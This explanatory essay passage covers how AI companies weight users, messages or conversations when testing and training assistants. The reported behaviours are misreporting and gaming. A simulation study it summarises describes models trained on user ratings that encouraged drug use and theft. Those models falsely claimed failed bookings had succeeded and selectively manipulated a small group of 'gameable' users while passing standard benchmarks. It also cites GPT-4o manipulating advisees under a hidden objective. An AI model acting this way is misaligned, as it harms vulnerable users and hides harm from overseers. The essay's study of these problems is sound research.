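3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if users had given a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as if they had given a thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second.

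At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use and theft, told users it had booked tickets when the booking had failed, and agreed with extreme political views.

The researchers thought it unrealistic that every user in therapy-like conversations would reward harmful advice, so they split those users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot approved of something harmful, while the others rated it more sensibly. Notes at the start of each conversation described the gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

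Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It could earn high ratings from both groups this way. In one pair of conversations that were nearly identical except for the character traits in the notes, the model gave different advice.

The way the researchers chose training examples may have given a small group of users a large effect. Each round drew 160 conversations per environment and used ten as positive examples. In the 2% condition, about three of the 160 would come from gameable users. If the researchers ranked all users together and those three gave top ratings, they would supply 30% of the positive examples, despite being 2% of users and sending no more messages than anyone else.

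A minority of users can therefore shape a model without using it heavily. Weighting users equally also makes the damage harder to see. If the model gave harmful advice to all the gameable users and nobody else, the rate of harmful advice would be 2% when averaged equally across users. If those users were also the heavy users from the example of 1,000, the per-message rate would be 67%. A company that switched to equal weights to limit heavy users' influence would no longer have the higher figure to alert it to the harm.

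The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as it had before training. Those benchmarks didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behavior.

The researchers also tested whether the model depended on being told that a user was gullible. Half of the users in these tests were gameable. The model learned the pattern even faster when the only cue was a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the others. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to infer from the conversation which users were gameable, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others, who would never have rewarded it for doing so.

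Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data reduced the problem in some situations. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

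The simulations show that such targeting is possible, but not how often it happens. The researchers built the gameable users' behavior into the experiment and trained models that are small by today's standards, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They argue that an experiment with real users would be costly and ethically difficult. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined user ratings with changes to memory. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly. It didn't report whether the model treated some users differently from others.

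Later studies have tested parts of the argument on people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a paper on manipulation of vulnerable users, describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. A company that trained a model on such ratings would reward the manipulation. But Sabour's team gave the model its objective, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to manipulate from real users' ratings, or that it would target 2% of users.

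### Hyperactive users at Facebook

Facebook considered limiting its heaviest users' influence years before ChatGPT existed. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a 2020 Wall Street Journal article by Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman, describes the plan. Facebook's ranking system spread posts partly according to how many people liked, shared and commented on them, so "hyperactive" users strongly influenced what everyone else saw. A proposal called Sparing Sharing would have reduced the spread of content that these users disproportionately favored. It would have affected content popular on the far left and far right the most, and given moderate users more influence.

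Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of policy, objected to the proposal by asking what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members shared constantly to sell cookies. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved the proposal but told the team to cut its weighting by 80%. Kaplan's objection also applies to assistants, since a programmer who sends 300 messages a day may have good reasons and useful opinions.

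The report doesn't give the formula, but the example of 1,000 users can illustrate the effect of such a reduction. Suppose the full proposal had replaced message weights with equal weights, and the weakened proposal had moved the weights only a fifth of the way toward equal. The 20 heavy users' share of the total weight would fall from 67% to 54%, and the measured change in the reply rate would fall from +5.7 points to +4.0. The company would still release a version that lowered the rate for 98% of its users. The result would turn negative only after the weights had moved about two-thirds of the way to equal.

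## Which unit suits which decision

A company buying computing power needs to know what the average message costs, so it needs an average over messages. An average over users is more useful when a company is about to replace its assistant with a new version and needs to know how the change will affect the people who use it. Each unit suits some decisions and is open to serious objections in others.

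### Weighting by use

Costs grow with use, so a per-message average suits decisions about cost. Suppose a new version makes replies 10% longer for the 20 heavy users in the 1,000-user example and leaves other replies unchanged. The company would generate 6.7% more text, because the heavy users receive 67% of the replies. The equal-user average of reply length would rise by only 0.2%, so a company that relied on it would buy too little capacity.

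Exposure to faults also grows with use. If one reply in 1,000 contains a serious error, the 20 heavy users will receive about 40 of the month's 60 errors. Benefits may grow with use too, since a programmer who gets 50 useful answers probably gains more than someone who gets one.

Many companies have published work that weights averages by use. Nie and colleagues at eBay list LinkedIn, Microsoft, Uber and Yandex as examples, and say that eBay slightly prefers this average for experiments on search. One advantage is that analysts can easily trace a change in the rate to its numerator or denominator. They can also use the delta method to calculate a valid margin of error for the rate, as *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) explains for clicks per page view.

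The main objection to weighting by use is that it treats compulsive minutes as value. If someone means to chat for ten minutes and stays for three hours, a total of minutes counts that evening as 18 times as good as the one they planned. Measures of costs and faults avoid this problem because they don't treat long use as good. A per-message error rate, for example, assumes only that each message is another chance of an error. But engagement metrics do treat more use as better, and the studies of dependence give reason to doubt that assumption for some heavy users.

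Even a fault rate can mislead when faults change how much people do. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google measured outages in Gmail, Drive and its other office products. A common measure is the success ratio, the share of requests that succeed. At one customer with more than 100,000 users, a few people had connected an outside program that copied their mailboxes. The program couldn't handle large mailboxes and kept retrying, and the failed retries lowered the whole customer's success ratio. The problem affected only those few people, and they could still read their email.

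Google's replacement counts minutes instead of requests. After a successful request, the time until the user's next request counts as uptime, and after a failed one it counts as downtime. Long gaps (over 30 minutes in Gmail) don't count. The metric is all users' total uptime divided by the sum of their uptime and downtime.

Hauer and his co-authors say that this weights each user equally, but the formula adds up minutes, so someone active for five hours counts 30 times as much as someone active for ten minutes. Suppose one person is active for 300 minutes, 30 of them downtime, and ten others are active for ten minutes each with no downtime. Google's formula gives 92.5%, while averaging each person's own percentage gives 99.1%. The metric removes most of the distortion from retries, which may explain its appeal outside Google. *User Uptime in Practice* (Mukherji, 2021) describes Pinterest's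 use of it and lists "overactive users" among the problems with success rates.

### Weighting by conversation

People often come to an assistant with one job to do, so a conversation roughly corresponds to one job. A programmer who needs 30 messages to fix a bug and a cook who converts cups to grams in one message each get one job done. A per-message average would give the bug 30 times as much weight. It would also give more weight to jobs the assistant handled badly, because failed attempts add messages.

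But thread boundaries are arbitrary, so the same questions can make one conversation or many. In the example of 1,000 users, the companion-style users' conversations average 50 messages, and each counts the same as a light user's two-message exchange.

A company can reduce the first problem by dividing threads into sessions or tasks, fixing the rule before a test, and repeating the analysis with other cut-offs, as Li and colleagues did for Agnes AI. This works reasonably well for practical requests but less well for companionship, where there may be no task to finish and the important measure is how much of a person's day the assistant takes up.

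Lawmakers face the same choice of unit. A bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 would bar companies from offering minors chatbots with addictive features. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) reports that those features include allowing conversations to last more than two hours. Unless the law defined a conversation carefully, a teenager could chat all evening without reaching the limit by opening a new thread every 110 minutes.

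A daily total avoids this loophole because it is the same however many threads a user opens. China's rules on AI companions took effect the same month, and a student told Global Times that her app now shows pop-ups with the time she has spent chatting that day (*New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions*, 2026).

### Weighting users equally

A launch changes the product for every user, but occasional users have almost no influence on a per-message average. On one Google service, Hauer and colleagues found that 99% of active users generated fewer than 100 events each during the study period, while the other 1% generated 62% of all events. The success ratio for the whole service was close to the ratio for that 1%.

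Companies also have commercial reasons to count people equally. Xie and colleagues warn that launch decisions based only on event-level metrics could neglect lighter users, which would hurt a company trying to expand in developing countries. Nie and his co-authors at eBay quote an experimentation textbook by Ron Kohavi and others that generally recommends the equal-user average because bots and other outliers affect it less. The eBay researchers call this average a "fairness metric" and say it is the preferred choice for advertising experiments.

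People may send few messages because the assistant served them badly. Someone who asks two questions, gets two wrong answers and never returns would have almost no weight in a per-message average. A per-user average gives that person the same weight as someone who relies on the assistant all day. This can seem odd, since a person who sends two messages a month may have little at stake, but two messages can also matter a great deal, for example if they concern the dose of a medicine.

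A company that finds both extremes unreasonable could weight each person by the square root of their message count. In the example, heavy users would have 17% of the weight, and the reply rate would change by −0.8 points, compared with −2.7 in the equal-user average and +5.7 in the per-message average. A company that uses the square root is judging that someone with 100 times as many messages should count ten times as much. The data can't show that this judgment is correct, and the company should make it before seeing the results.

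People who have left are harder to account for because they have no reply rate to average. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* shows that short tests also miss many light users who haven't left. The company should therefore report both the average reply rate and the share of assigned users who sent anything.

### How equal weights can hide harm

Some harms are likely to fall mainly on heavy users. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. An equal-user average could easily miss such a problem.

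Suppose 1% of both light and heavy users show signs of harm, such as being unable to stop when they want to. Under a new version, the figure rises to 11% among heavy users and stays at 1% among light users. Because heavy users are only 2% of all users, the equal-user average rises by just 0.2 points. If the company weights users by the number of messages they send, the average rises by 6.7 points.

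A rule of thumb gives the number of users needed in each group of an A/B test to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold:

n = 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. For the equal-user average, p is 0.011 and δ is 0.002, so n is about 43,500. For the heavy users alone, p is 0.06 and δ is 0.10, so n is about 90. To get 90 heavy users in each group by random sampling, the company would need to enroll about 4,500 people per group.

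| Analysis | Old version | New version | Users enrolled per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, weighted equally | 1.0% | 1.2% | 43,500 |
| All users, weighted by messages | 1.0% | 7.7% | 4,400 |
| Heavy users only | 1.0% | 11.0% | 4,500 |

The figure for the per-message average uses the same rule, with a variance from the delta method. This average needs about as many people as the separate analysis because nearly all of its variation comes from the heavy users. But it doesn't show who was harmed, so the company would still have to break the result down. All three figures are approximate. With only about one case expected under the old version and ten under the new one, an exact test would need a little over 100 heavy users per group instead of 90.

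The per-message average is much worse than the per-user average at detecting harm to light users. If the share of users showing signs of harm doubled from 1% to 2% among light users and stayed at 1% among heavy users, the company could detect the change with about 2,400 people per group by weighting users equally, but would need about 330,000 if it weighted them by message count.

### Reporting by level of use

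The company can avoid choosing between these blind spots by reporting results separately for light, moderate and heavy users, counting each person once within their group. It can also set a safety limit for the heaviest group and refuse to launch any version that exceeds it, even if the overall average is good.

Research on ChatGPT supports this approach. Phang and colleagues found signs of dependence mainly among heavy users, and concluded that it is important to focus on specific groups of users "instead of just aggregate platform behavior". Google's engineers plotted separate curves for hyperactive and typical users when their two outage metrics disagreed. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, often breaks down experiments by country, age, gender and platform, as Cai and Wang explain in *A Systematic Paradigm for Detecting, Surfacing, and Characterizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (HTE)* (2022).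 A company with such a system could add level of use with little technical work.

Checking a safety limit requires data on many heavy users. If none of 90 heavy users shows signs of harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3.3% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 heavy users with no cases, which means enrolling about 15,000 people at random. The company knows who its heavy users are and could recruit them directly, but that would expose more of the people most at risk to an untested version.

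Any cut-off for heavy use is somewhat arbitrary. The top 1% and the top 5% can give different results, and so can ranking users by messages or by minutes. Phang and colleagues ranked the participants in their trial by time because people speaking to ChatGPT may exchange messages at a different rate from people typing. A group defined by volume also mixes companion-style users with power users. If heavy users were split evenly between the two, an 11% rate of harm could mean that 21% of the companion-style users and 1% of the power users were harmed.

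The heaviest users may not be the people who respond most strongly to a change, either. In *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2023) analyzed an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter showed some people's posts more prominently, which brought them more likes, retweets and replies. The researchers estimated that each extra reaction led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on Twitter, and the most responsive 1% to spend at least 2.12 more minutes each. That 1% had older accounts and more connections but used Twitter less regularly than other users. The estimates come from a statistical model and concern reactions on Twitter rather than chatbots, but they suggest that a company should also look for strong responses outside its heaviest users.

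More groups also mean more false alarms. With four levels of use and ten metrics, a company makes 40 comparisons, and about two of them would look significant by chance at the 5% threshold. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* describes how ShareChat and Moj use it when a test includes several new versions. After correcting for 40 comparisons, the company would need about 190 heavy users per group instead of 90 to detect the same harm.

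Xie, Chen and Shi (2018), in *False discovery rate controlled heterogeneous treatment effect detection for online controlled experiments*, propose a less strict approach for Snap that limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects analysts flag. For safety, a company could also name one measure of harm in the heaviest group before the test and not correct that measure for multiple comparisons. This would raise the risk of delaying a launch over a false alarm, but it would lower the risk of missing a harm that would reach every heavy user.

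The company also has to link each person's conversations over time, which reduces their privacy. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers that saved only category labels, not the conversations, but they still tied those labels to internal user identifiers. They also argue that experiments on people's emotional well-being require informed consent, especially those that look for negative effects. Asking for consent is fairer to users, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Publishing rates for small groups can also expose individuals, since 5% of 20 heavy users is one person.

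Finally, the new version can change who counts as a heavy user. Suppose 20 heavy users have an 11% rate of harm, and the new version leads 20 moderate users with a 1% rate to write just as much. The rate among heavy users then falls to 6%, although nobody is better off. To prevent this, the company can group people by their use before the test. Xie and colleagues at Snap counted each person's events in the week before an experiment and split users at the mean. In the example of 1,000 users, that rule would separate the 20 heavy users from everyone else.

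Groups fixed in advance can also hide heavy use that begins during the test. A light user who starts talking to the assistant for six hours a day because of the new version stays in the light group, where averaging with 900 or so other people may obscure the change. So the company should also report how many people in each version moved from light to heavy use during the test.

### Matching units to decisions

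For a launch, the equal-user average is the best starting point because the decision affects people, but the company should also calculate the per-message average. Differences between the two can reveal something that neither shows alone. During a long Google Drive incident, the success ratio and the minutes-based metric fell together, then diverged on the 18th day. Hauer and colleagues report that the divergence led engineers to a second fault, which an attempted repair of the first had introduced.

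A limit on training examples per user keeps a few people from supplying most of the data. A model can still learn to treat a small group badly, as happened in the simulations where 2% of users were gameable. The company therefore also has to test the trained model on conversations like those of its heaviest and most vulnerable users.

Well-being concerns what happens to a person over weeks, so the user is the natural unit for monitoring it. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages, so classifying messages one at a time would miss some of them. The company has tested "safety summaries" as part of its work on this problem. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. User preferences would therefore have given OpenAI no reason to add the feature, whatever the unit of averaging.

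Public reports should give at least two units. When OpenAI published its estimates of distress in October 2025, it gave shares of both weekly users and messages, which is more informative than either alone. It announced improvements at the same time, but measured them per response. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that undesired responses fell by 39% to 52% compared with GPT-4o in expert evaluations. That rate doesn't show how many people received fewer undesired responses.

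| Decision | Unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity planning | Totals and per-message averages, at the busiest hours | Computing costs depend on how much people write and when, whoever they are. |
| Launching a new version | Equal-user average, with the per-message average beside it and a safety limit for the heaviest group | A launch affects people, but an equal-user average can miss serious harm to a few of them. |
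| Choosing training examples | Replies, with a limit per user | Without a limit, the people who write most supply most of the examples. |
| Measuring whether tasks succeed | Conversations, divided into tasks where possible | A task that takes 30 messages is still one task. |
| Monitoring well-being | Users, followed over time and grouped by their earlier level of use | Harm happens to people, and its signs may appear only across many conversations. |
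| Public reporting | Shares of users and of messages for the same period, plus the share of use from the heaviest 1% | Readers can see both how many people a problem affects and how concentrated use is. |
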